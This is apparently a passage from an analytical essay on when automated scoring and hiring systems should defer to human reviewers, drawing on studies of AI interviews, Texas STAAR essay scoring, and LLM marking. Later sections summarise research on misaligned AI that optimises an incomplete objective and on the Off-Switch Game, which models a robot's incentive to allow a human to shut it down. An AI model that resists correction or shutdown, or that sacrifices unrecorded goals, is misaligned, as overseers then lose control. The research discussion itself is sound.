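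The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and three quarters of the people invited didn't complete it. In the first experiment, those who completed it spent about 650 hours on it in total. The platform doesn't pay for that time, so an employer's calculation of costs won't include it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar requirement in another field experiment. According to Aka and colleagues, that requirement cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and it put off women and the best-qualified people most.

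Aka and colleagues didn't measure job performance, and two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company in his study.

These experiments are sometimes easy to mistake for evidence that AI should choose whom to hire. The table shows who did what.

| Study | What the machine did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Rated applicants | Managers, who could ignore the rating |
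| Li and colleagues | Chose whom to interview, in a simulation | The company's staff made the actual hiring decisions |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Recruiters |
| Aka and colleagues | Conducted interviews and rated skills | Recruiters chose the shortlist and hiring managers made the final decision |

Only Li and colleagues compared automated selection with human selection, using old records. The gains in the two interview studies came from giving human decision-makers better information. Neither study tested having the AI also accept or reject people, or send only some of them to a recruiter.

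### Deferring when an answer lacks evidence

An applicant who gives an incomplete answer may lack a skill or may not have mentioned it. An average score can hide this difference. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a rule that treats missing evidence as a reason to defer rather than reject.

An AI model judged each interview answer on three criteria and classified the evidence for each as positive, negative or insufficient. The system then applied these rules:

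- If all three criteria had positive evidence, advance the candidate.
- If any criterion had negative evidence, don't advance the candidate.
- Otherwise, defer.

A second check verified that the words the model quoted as evidence appeared in the answer. A third tested whether decisions were stable across three differently worded versions of each answer. If the versions meant the same thing but the system's decisions differed, it deferred all three.

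The comparison method used an ordinary pair of cutoffs. The model scored each criterion from 1 to 4, and the system advanced candidates who averaged at least 3, rejected those who averaged 1.5 or below, and deferred the rest. The table gives the results for 216 test answers. Disagreement is the share of the system's decisions that differed from a set of reference decisions.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement |
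|---|---|---|
| Scores with two cutoffs | 71.30% | 1.95% |
| Evidence rules | 92.59% | 4.50% |
| Evidence rules and quotation check | 90.28% | 4.10% |
| Evidence rules, quotation check and stability check | 85.19% | 3.80% |

The full system settled 30 more answers than the two cutoffs did, with four more disagreements. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the burden of reviews compares with the harm from mistakes. It also isn't clear that the evidence rules were responsible. Alsayed kept the cutoffs fixed, but moving them closer together would also have settled more answers, perhaps with fewer disagreements. A fair test would compare the methods when they settle the same share of answers.

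The stability check found few mistakes in this test. It deferred 11 answers that the system would otherwise have settled, and ten of the system's original decisions on them had agreed with the reference. All ten came from groups in which the system advanced two versions of an answer and deferred the third, so the check sent two apparently good decisions to review because of one doubtful version.

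With the examination board's costs and error rates, deferral is worthwhile when the program is wrong more than 20% of the time. Only one of the 11 newly deferred decisions (9%) disagreed with the reference, so reviewing them would not have been worthwhile. But in an earlier round of testing, 11 of the 26 decisions the check deferred (42%) disagreed, so the check would have been well worth having. With results this different, an employer can't assume that unstable decisions are usually wrong.

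All of these figures measure agreement with AI-assisted reference decisions. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers, and the same family of models did most of the labeling for the reference decisions. If the models share a blind spot, the system and the reference can agree and both be wrong. No real applicants took part, and no one observed job performance. Groups of answers also shared the same scenario, so the 216 answers provide less evidence than 216 separate candidates would.

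Still, the distinction between missing and negative evidence is useful in practice. If a candidate for a supervisor's job describes how he planned a shift but not how he handled a conflict, the easiest response is to ask him about the conflict. A two-minute question may settle a case that would otherwise need a full review.

### When many employers use the same screening

If several firms buy their program from the same vendor, the people one firm rejects may be rejected everywhere, without any recruiter reading their applications. A firm can contribute to this problem even if it sets its deferral rule sensibly, and it can't see that the problem exists.

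*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A model for each position compares an applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff and gives a score from 0 to 1. Applicants who score below 0.5 get the label "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications to a position got this label. The researchers treat it as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to read the applications that get it.

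Among people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or one in 25, were rejected from all ten. If rejections had been independent, with 41.8% of applicants rejected from each position, only about one in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten.

We would expect some of that gap even without shared software. A person who would be bad at all ten jobs should score badly for all ten, and rejection rates differ between positions. The researchers point out that rejections looked independent in an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large US firms. But those applications were fictional and similar in quality, so employers had less reason to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure how well the scores predict job performance, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have been good employees.

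However, shared software clearly causes some of the repetition. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and a model that rejects an applicant at one company will also reject them at the next. Pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results can count against them in every application they make during that time.

Suppose a program has a 60% chance of rejecting a good applicant. If ten employers use programs that make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject him is about 0.6%. If they all use the same program, the chance is 60%, and applying to more of them doesn't help.

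The vendor's models differ, so applying widely helps somewhat. The researchers ran every model on every applicant and found that each person would have been recommended for at least one position. But most people in the data applied to only one position, and applicants would each need to apply to 25 to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

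Averages can also hide differences between racial groups. US regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily passes this test. But 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An employer should therefore check each job separately rather than rely on the vendor's overall figures.

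A single firm's calculation of the net value of review includes none of this. For any one firm, reading the application of someone who scores 0.1 isn't worth £5 of the recruiter's time, even if no recruiter anywhere reads it. The firms also won't discover that the program is wrong about people like him, because none of them interviews him.

Applicants seem to value human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and others in which people thought better of an organization if a manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them.

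Having recruiters review a random sample of rejected applicants would help with both problems. If each employer did this for 5% of its rejected applicants, someone rejected by ten programs would have a 40% chance that at least one person would read his application. The logistics firm would read about 32 of its 650 rejected files, at a cost of about £160 plus any losses from interviewing people the recruiter wrongly approved. It would also learn something about the applicants its program turns away.

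## What the evidence from education shows

Texas uses an automated scoring engine to score every written answer in the English-language version of its school tests, known as STAAR. It then defers some answers to human scorers, who decide the score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from the reading and writing tests, of which about 28% went to people.

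Texas turned to automation after a redesign of its tests multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. State officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. That is roughly $2 to $3 for each of the seven million or so answers that the engine scored alone, and probably less, because the state also tests writing in science and social studies.

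### One essay's route through the Texas system

Suppose an eighth-grader writes an essay for the reading test. The scoring guide allows up to three points for ideas and two for grammar and spelling. The engine, which has learned to imitate human scores on earlier answers, gives the essay two points and one. It also calculates a confidence value, which estimates how likely a human scorer is to agree. Four rules then determine whether a person reads the essay:

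- If it has fewer than nine words, it scores zero and nobody reads it.
- About 10% of answers, chosen at random, go to human scorers.
- Answers with unusual features, such as words that weren't in the engine's training examples, go to expert scorers.
- Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence go to human scorers.

The answers that the automated engine scores with low confidence are often on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests, which the engine doesn't handle.

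If a person scores the essay, her score is final. She doesn't see the engine's score, so she can't copy it. A second person reads some of these essays, which shows the agency how often its scorers agree.

During scoring, the developers retrain the engine on the new human scores from the random sample, and the retrained engine scores every essay again. If it has low confidence in its score for an essay that the first version scored with high confidence, the essay still goes to a person. This is partly why people read more than 25% of the essays.

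Scoring systems also need a rule for settling disagreements between markers. In Texas, the human score always replaces the engine's. The French Knowledge Test, a language exam used for immigration and citizenship, has two people rate every essay independently on a six-level scale. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* that a third person rates the essay if the first two ratings differ by more than one level. In their sample of 27,683 essays, only about 3% of the pairs of ratings differed that much, so this rule adds little work.

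### Whether Texas sends people the right answers

The automated scoring engine did badly on the answers it scored with low confidence, which the Texas Education Agency takes as a sign that routing those answers to human scorers works. But to know whether the routing improves accuracy, the agency also has to know how accurate its human scorers are on the same answers.

The engine and the human scorers agreed very often on answers with unfamiliar words, so human review rarely changed the score. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to people, although they looked like good candidates for novelty rejection.

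Another weakness of the confidence rule is that it always defers the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence. If the engine improved until it scored about 95% of those answers correctly, the rule would still send the same number to human scorers, while a threshold based on the probability of a mistake would send fewer.

Texas also requires people to score at least 25% of answers. The agency has considered relying only on the retrained engine to pick answers for review, which might leave it short of 25%. In that case, it suggests raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample. A larger random sample would be better if the extra reviews are unlikely to change many scores, because it would help the agency detect mistakes among answers the engine scored with confidence.

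### Requests for a second score

School districts in Texas can pay $50 to have a person rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. In 2025, the Dallas school district asked for more than 5,400 rescores. About 35% came back higher, compared with about 43% the year before, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, an article by ATPE, an association of Texas educators.

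These figures cover only answers submitted for review, so the share of all scores that were too low could be much smaller than 35%. Suppose the engine gives too few points to 3,000 of a district's 100,000 answers. If teachers request reviews of 5,000 suspicious answers, and 1,750 of those were scored too low, 35% of the requests will succeed even though only 3% of all scores were too low.

The third-grade results are harder to explain by districts carefully choosing which tests to challenge. In Dallas, 85% of rescored third-grade tests received higher scores, as did 70% statewide at the time of the article. Rates that high would justify checking a random sample of third-grade essays to see whether the problem extended beyond the ones districts had challenged.

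Fees also affect who gets a review. At a 35% success rate, 100 requests cost a district up to $3,250 and raise 35 scores, or up to about $93 per raised score. A wealthy district may find that worthwhile when a poorer one doesn't, even if their students have equally strong cases.

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays by students whose total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*. A state law requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, and the state started early, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

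This rule directs reviews to students whose result might change. One more point on an essay can move a student into a higher level if they are one point short, but not if they are five points short. The engine's confidence doesn't indicate how close a student is to the next level, because it concerns a single answer and not the student's total.

However, the rule covers only students just below a level. Suppose scoring mistakes leave 100 students a point below a level and lift another 100 into it. If rescoring moves the first 100 up and nobody checks the second 100, the number of students at the higher level rises by 100, even though the original mistakes balanced out. A state that wants accurate results should rescore students on both sides of the cutoff, though it may reasonably decide that wrongly holding a student back is the worse mistake.

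### Mistakes that routine checks missed

In 2025, an AI scoring program gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on the Massachusetts state tests, as NBC10 Boston reported. A third-grade teacher in Lowell read her students' essays over the summer and noticed that the scores didn't match the work. The state eventually notified 145 districts.

People were already giving 10% of the essays a second reading. If they chose essays at random, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays, or roughly one per district. Scattered errors like these are easy to mistake for ordinary disagreements between markers. A teacher can read a whole class's essays together, and she knows how her students usually write. A testing agency could get some of the same benefit by grouping disagreements by school, question and scoring date, and by letting teachers see the essays and scores before the results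 become final.

Scoring mistakes also occur where no AI is involved. In September 2026, corrected scores in 11 Texas districts raised the state's ratings of nine schools and five districts. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that subject experts had found the mistakes in an annual review. The mistakes were in the scoring of very short answers, such as a number or a phrase. The state said that its scoring engine had graded none of these answers, so an audit of only the AI would have missed the mistakes.

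England takes a stricter position than Texas. In 2020, the government abandoned an algorithm for exam grades from Ofqual, the exam regulator, after protests. Ofqual stated in its 2024 policy on AI that using AI as the sole marker of students' work doesn't comply with its rules, which call for human judgement. Exam boards can still use AI to support their markers, for example by picking out marks that need a second look. The Texas system would break the English rule because its engine is the only marker for more than 70% of answers.

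### When models beat individual markers

Wilkens and colleagues found that a program can mark essays for the French Knowledge Test more accurately than a single human marker. They trained several models on past essays and tested them on 961 new ones. Between 9 and 55 people had rated each new essay, so the standard for measuring accuracy was much more reliable than usual. The table compares the best single model with two raters chosen at random for each essay.

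| | Exactly the right level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 67% | 99% |
| First human rater | 59% | 96% |
| Second human rater | 65% | 96% |

On the larger set of ordinary exam essays, the two human raters matched the official level 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the model. This comparison favored the raters because the official levels for these essays came mainly from their own ratings.

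One explanation is that each rater has personal habits, which a model trained on thousands of ratings by many people partly averages out. The exam's existing procedure, which uses two independent raters and a third for large disagreements, also averages out individual habits. The study didn't compare the model with this procedure, so the result doesn't show that the model could replace it.

The model relies heavily on spelling mistakes to recognise beginners. It made a serious error on a perfectly understandable essay because the candidate had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps due to a keyboard problem. It also can't detect when an essay is off topic, which human raters can. France Éducation international, which runs the exam, now uses an automated engine alongside human raters.

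The models also tended to fail on essays that human raters disagreed about. When four of the models were all correct, raters agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, compared with 63% when all four were wrong. So essays deferred because they are hard for a model to score may also be hard for the human reviewer.

### Confidence and disagreement between markers

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested whether a language model's stated confidence can identify difficult cases. The test used conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to a chatbot at Khan Academy, an online education provider. For each of 2,100 decisions, three experts had judged whether the student had shown a particular kind of understanding. The experts were unanimous on 90% of the decisions and split two to one on the rest.

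A small, cheap model made each decision first and gave its confidence as a percentage. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a larger model from the same company. No case went to a person, so the experiment tests how well confidence selects cases to defer but doesn't measure what human reviewers add.

In the table, kappa measures agreement with the majority of the experts after allowing for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

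| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when experts agreed | 90.9% | 82.4% | 99.4% |
| Average confidence when experts split | 83.3% | 76.9% | 98.0% |
| Share sent to the larger model | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, small model with routing | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, larger model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
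| Saving compared with using only the larger model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

All three small models were less confident when the experts disagreed, but the drop ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku to 1.4 for the Gemini model. The Gemini model used only three different confidence values, all close to 100%, so no threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers well.

Routing may also be less useful than choosing a better model. Claude Haiku alone agreed with the experts about as well as the larger GPT model did, and it cost $1.64 per 1,000 decisions compared with $6.88.

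When three expert markers split two to one, a marker chosen at random is wrong a third of the time if the majority is right. With the examination board's cost ratio of 0.1, deferring to one marker is then worthwhile only if the program's chance of error exceeds about 43%. Sending such a case to one marker would often be a waste, although sending it to two or three might not be.

The models' confidence was also least informative on cases where the experts split. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect decision, Claude Haiku was more confident about the correct one 88% of the time when the experts agreed, but only 62% when they split. Confidence can therefore help identify cases that will divide markers, but it can't reliably predict which decision will be counted as correct.

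### Scoring students' drawings

Drawings also test selective scoring, because students can show the same idea in many ways. *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used middle-school students' drawings of processes such as dye spreading through water. Experts had placed each drawing at one of three levels.

The researchers' program makes 20 slightly altered copies of a drawing, for example by cropping or rotating it. A program that gives a drawing one level when upright and another when slightly tilted is probably responding to something irrelevant. The program scores each copy, keeps the 75% with the clearest results, and averages the probabilities for each level. The drawing gets the level with the highest average. If that average, which serves as the program's confidence, is below a threshold, the drawing goes to a teacher.

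Across six questions, this method raised the average kappa from 0.708 to 0.760 and accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%. The program scored every drawing, so these gains came from averaging the copies rather than from deferral. The accuracy rates suggest that each question had only about 50 to 80 test drawings, so the improvement may amount to about eight drawings in total. Fang and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy generally rose together, but they don't report how many drawings a given threshold would defer or how accurate the program would be on the rest. A school would need a coverage-error curve to choose a threshold.

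### General-purpose models at three universities

The French and Texan programs learned from thousands of answers to the exams they score. Many university staff instead give an essay to a general-purpose language model and ask it for a mark. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

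The best results on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily were 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The best model differed between universities. The best instructions also differed. Giving Gemini the university's full marking criteria increased its average error by 1.26 marks out of 100, but doing the same for the other two models made almost no difference.

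All the models gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few. The table shows the average error of the three models' combined marks.

| Mark from the university | Average error of the combined models |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 or above (first class) | 11.9 too low |

If one assignment deserved 30 more marks than another, the combined models would typically give it only about eight more. This makes it difficult to use machine marks to choose cases for review. A university that reviewed only assignments with machine marks close to 70, the boundary for a first, would miss many first-class assignments because the models put them in the low 60s or below.

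The usual warning signs of a mistake didn't help much either. Corsi and colleagues found the models' stated confidence so uninformative that they left it out of their analysis. Each model gave nearly the same mark when asked again, even when that mark was wrong. Comparing the models with each other was also unreliable, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas independent errors would have done so on 19%. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

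Some of the disagreement may have come from inconsistent human marking. Each assignment had only one official mark, and older studies of psychology degrees found correlations between two markers as low as 0.47 in compulsory courses. But this doesn't easily explain why the models responded more strongly to writing style. Measures of style and length, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks and 11.1% in the human marks. Complicated sentences raised the machine marks but had no detectable effect on the human ones.

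The differences between universities remained when the researchers compared assignments with similar grades. Only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge came from their different mixes of grades. A university therefore can't rely on another university's test of the same model. It has to compare the model's marks with human marks on a sample of its own students' work, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Models that have learned from local examples may do better, but this study didn't test any.

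### Why a cheaper model can cost more

The price of running a model is often a small part of the cost of scoring. Gui (2026), in *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, proposes comparing scoring systems by their cost per defensible score:

total expected cost ÷ expected number of usable scores.

The total cost includes human reviews, training data, monitoring and disputes. The institution first excludes any system that falls short on validity, reliability or fairness, so a low price can't make up for poor scoring.

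Gui compares two hypothetical models. Model A costs 1 cent an essay but sends 20% of essays to people. Model B costs 5 cents but sends only 5%. At 50 cents a review, the costs per essay are

- Model A: $0.01 + 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.11
- Model B: $0.05 + 0.05 × $0.50 = $0.075

Model B costs five times as much to run but is cheaper overall. Suppose it also needs 8,000 human-scored essays for training instead of 2,000. At $3 each, the extra essays add $18,000. Model B saves 3.5 cents an essay, so it recovers that cost only after about 514,000 essays. That makes it the better choice for a large state, but a small exam board should choose Model A.

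The result also depends on the price of a review. At $50 an hour, 50 cents pays for only 36 seconds of a reader's time. If a proper review costs $3, Model A costs $0.61 an essay and Model B $0.20, and Model B recovers its extra training cost after about 44,000 essays.

A fixed review quota can reverse the comparison. If a contract requires people to review exactly 25% of essays, Model B can no longer save money by needing fewer reviews. Its remaining advantage is that its more reliable scores may lead to fewer disputes. If students dispute 2% of Model A's scores and 0.4% of Model B's, and each dispute costs $5, Model B saves $0.08 per essay on disputes.

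| Cost per essay, before training data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own review rate | $0.110 | $0.075 |
| People review 25% of essays | $0.135 | $0.175 |
| People review 25%, and disputes included | $0.235 | $0.195 |

With the quota, Model A is cheaper if the budget excludes the cost of disputes. If the budget includes it, Model B saves 4 cents an essay and recovers its extra training cost after 450,000 essays. An institution that ignored disputes would therefore choose the more expensive model for a large exam.

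Unlike a fixed share, a minimum changes a model's review rate only if that rate is below the minimum. If people had to review at least 10% of essays, Model A's review rate would stay at 20%. Model B's would rise to 10%, and its cost would be $0.10 before disputes, so it would still be slightly cheaper than Model A. The 25% minimum in Texas is higher than either model's own rate, so it would have the same effect as a fixed share of 25%.

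These prices are illustrative. Gui has no evidence yet that more training data reduces the number of reviews a model needs. An institution could test this by training the same model on samples of different sizes and counting how many answers fall below its confidence threshold.

### When an accurate score doesn't change who gets help

Schools also use scores to decide which students need attention. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which students are unlikely to graduate on time, so that staff can help them. This resembles deferral because the system flags a student and a person decides what to do.

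*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data. The system ranked students well by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no benefit.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools need a score for each student to direct help well. In Wisconsin, the risk of dropping out depends heavily on a student's school and district. The researchers argue that a simple rule using only information about schools and districts could direct help just as efficiently, even if the individual scores are highly accurate and the help works.

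Suppose a district has two schools with 100 students each. Without help, 40 students at the first school and five at the second will drop out. The district can tutor 100 students, and tutoring helps one in five of those who would have dropped out graduate.

| How the district chooses 100 students | Likely dropouts who get tutoring | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the first school | 40 | 8 |
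| Perfect individual scores | 45 | 9 |

Even a perfect score adds only one graduate, because nearly all the students it identifies would have received tutoring anyway. A real score would add less. If the score costs as much as tutoring another 40 students, the district should buy the tutoring, because 40 more places at the second school would reach two of its five likely dropouts on average. The district also wouldn't have to build or maintain a prediction system.

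The answer changes if there are only 45 places. Choosing students at random from the first school would then reach 18 likely dropouts and produce between three and four extra graduates. Choosing them by perfect risk scores would reach 45 likely dropouts and produce nine extra graduates. Individual scores are therefore most useful when places are few and risk varies widely among students at the same school.

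Before a district pays for a more accurate score, it can list the students who would get help under the current rule and those who would get help under the new score, then count how many names differ. If the lists are almost the same, the new score can't do much good, however accurate it is.

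## Where deferral rules fail when goals are only partly recorded

The logistics firm could correct its retention scores because it could estimate how retention relates to good work. It can't do the same for an unrecorded goal, one that appears nowhere in its data. A deferral rule that learns only from the data may therefore let the system decide cases that a person should review.

### A review that pays but looks like a loss

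Suppose the firm also wants supervisors who train new staff well. Its managers think this is worth an extra £50 for each such applicant they interview, but neither the application form nor the accounts record it. One applicant in five has this quality, regardless of score, and the recruiter can recognise it from the covering letter.

If 100 applicants score 0.2, the firm's rule rejects them all because interviewing each one has a recorded payoff of −£20. If the recruiter reads the files instead, she advances the 20 good trainers and rejects the other 80.

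| | True payoff | Recorded payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 applicants advanced | 20 × (£50 − £20) = £600 | 20 × −£20 = −£400 |
| 100 reviews at £5 | −£500 | −£500 |
| Total | £100 | −£900 |

The reviews gain the firm £1 per applicant, but the records show a loss of £9. If the firm trains a deferral rule on these records, the rule will stop deferring applicants who score 0.2.

The firm's checks on its reviewers would also count against deferring these cases. Measured by the recorded payoff, the reviewer's verdict has no information value, because the firm does best by rejecting everyone at this score whatever she decides. Her overrides also look careless, since 16 of the 20 people she advances will prove unsuitable at interview.

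A review at this score is worthwhile when

share of good trainers × (£50 − £20) > £5,

which means that more than one applicant in six must be a good trainer. One in five is only just enough. If the quality were worth £45 instead of £50, the reviews would gain nothing. They would also gain nothing if the recruiter mistook five of the other 80 applicants for good trainers, because advancing those five would lose £100.

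Suppose the firm did include the £50 in its payoffs, and the recruiter judged both suitability and training ability. The deferral band would then run from 0.15 to about 0.54, instead of from 0.283 to 0.575. It would move down because even an applicant with a low score might be a good trainer.

### Why a confident score doesn't help

A score of 0.2 provides no evidence about whether the applicant would train people well. A more accurate program would have the same limitation. So would better measures of confidence, such as disagreement between several versions of the program, because all the versions learn from the same records.

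The problem can be worse for applicants with the highest scores. The firm worked out earlier that even a perfect recruiter isn't worth £5 for applicants who score above 0.875. At 0.95, she could save it an average of only £2 per applicant. But suppose one in ten applicants with this score would bully the crew, which does £200 of harm that the firm never records. Interviewing one of them gains £55 according to the firm's records but actually loses £145. A recruiter who finds the bullies by calling references saves the firm an average of £14.50 per applicant, nearly three times the cost of a review. The firm's upper limit on the value of a review therefore holds only for the payoffs it has included.

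A program can't always detect that information is missing. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes an automated system that decided who qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The form was complete, so a rule that defers cases with missing answers would not have sent it to human review. A person who knew the purpose of the question would have noticed the problem immediately.

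### What happens when a system optimises part of a goal

Leaving out a goal can do more damage as a system gets better at pursuing the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model. A person values several attributes and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all compete for limited resources. The machine keeps increasing its score on that objective as far as those resources allow.

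The machine can always do a little better by taking resources from an omitted attribute, as long as some remain to take. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will therefore be at its minimum. The main theorem concerns how bad this is for the person. For any level of utility, however low, the machine eventually takes the person below it if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (The formal condition is that the feasible states at or above each level of utility form a compact set.)
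- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, in a version of the model where each attribute contributes separately to utility and yields diminishing returns on the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the system's objective includes only the first two. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues until the last two reach zero, the first two reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to about 14. The designers would see good results at first and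 might conclude that the objective was sound.

Unlike this machine, a hiring program chooses from a fixed set of applicants. If training ability is unrelated to the score, about a fifth of the people it advances will be good trainers, however well it optimises the score. The theorem applies better where an institution can trade one goal for another. A school judged only on test results can keep moving hours from science experiments to test practice until no experiments are left.

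The recruiter's time is the one resource the firm can move in this way. A rule trained on the recorded payoff will take her away from files where she would find good trainers. But the resulting loss can't exceed what those reviews would have gained, so the theorem gives reason for concern about deferral rules but doesn't predict disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any improvement in its objective is a real improvement. This is difficult when nobody has listed them. The second is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the machine never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. An employer could likewise review its payoffs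 every few months and, if good trainers have become scarce, start counting training ability before the shortage gets worse.

### Why uncertainty about the payoff favors deferring

In the example, the rule stopped deferring because it treated −£20 as the known payoff. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why that matters. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Its designers built it to maximise the human's utility, but it may be uncertain about U.

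The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the payoff from deferring, and the second is the payoff of the best decision now. This is the value of a review before subtracting its cost.

A human who never makes mistakes allows an action only when its utility, U, is positive. Deferring to her therefore can't do harm, and it is better than deciding now if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, deferring to her adds nothing, and deferring to someone who might choose wrongly makes the result worse.

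For the applicants at 0.2, U is £30 for the good trainers and −£20 for the rest. The average is −£10, so the best immediate decision is to reject. Deferring to a recruiter who never makes mistakes gains 0.2 × £30 = £6 per applicant, the same £600 per hundred applicants as before. A program that takes U to be −£20 for everyone calculates a gain of zero.

The incentive weakens as the human makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

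π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

When β is close to zero, she makes almost no mistakes, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. The table applies this to the applicants at 0.2.

| β, in pounds | Good trainers advanced | Others advanced | Gain per applicant before the £5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | £6.00 |
| 10 | 95% | 12% | £3.81 |
| 20 | 82% | 27% | £0.60 |
| 30 | 73% | 34% | −£1.04 |

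Even the second recruiter isn't worth her £5, although she recognises nearly all the good trainers. Four fifths of the applicants aren't good trainers, so a small error rate among them matters a lot.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random.

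Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Overconfidence makes a system hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. The researchers also give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

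The game covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. It also assumes that she acts on the goal the robot is meant to serve, whereas a recruiter may have other priorities. Still, the game is useful because it prompts the firm to check whether any deferral rule treats the payoffs as known when they aren't.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's 2020 exam grades show what can happen when an institution defers only where its model lacks data. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject.

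Ofqual judged that these grades were too generous overall. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual therefore used a model to predict how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, based on the school's past results and adjusted for any change in its students' earlier attainment. The teachers' rankings helped determine whose grades to adjust.

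The system gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current entries and past data. Ofqual said it did this because no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups.

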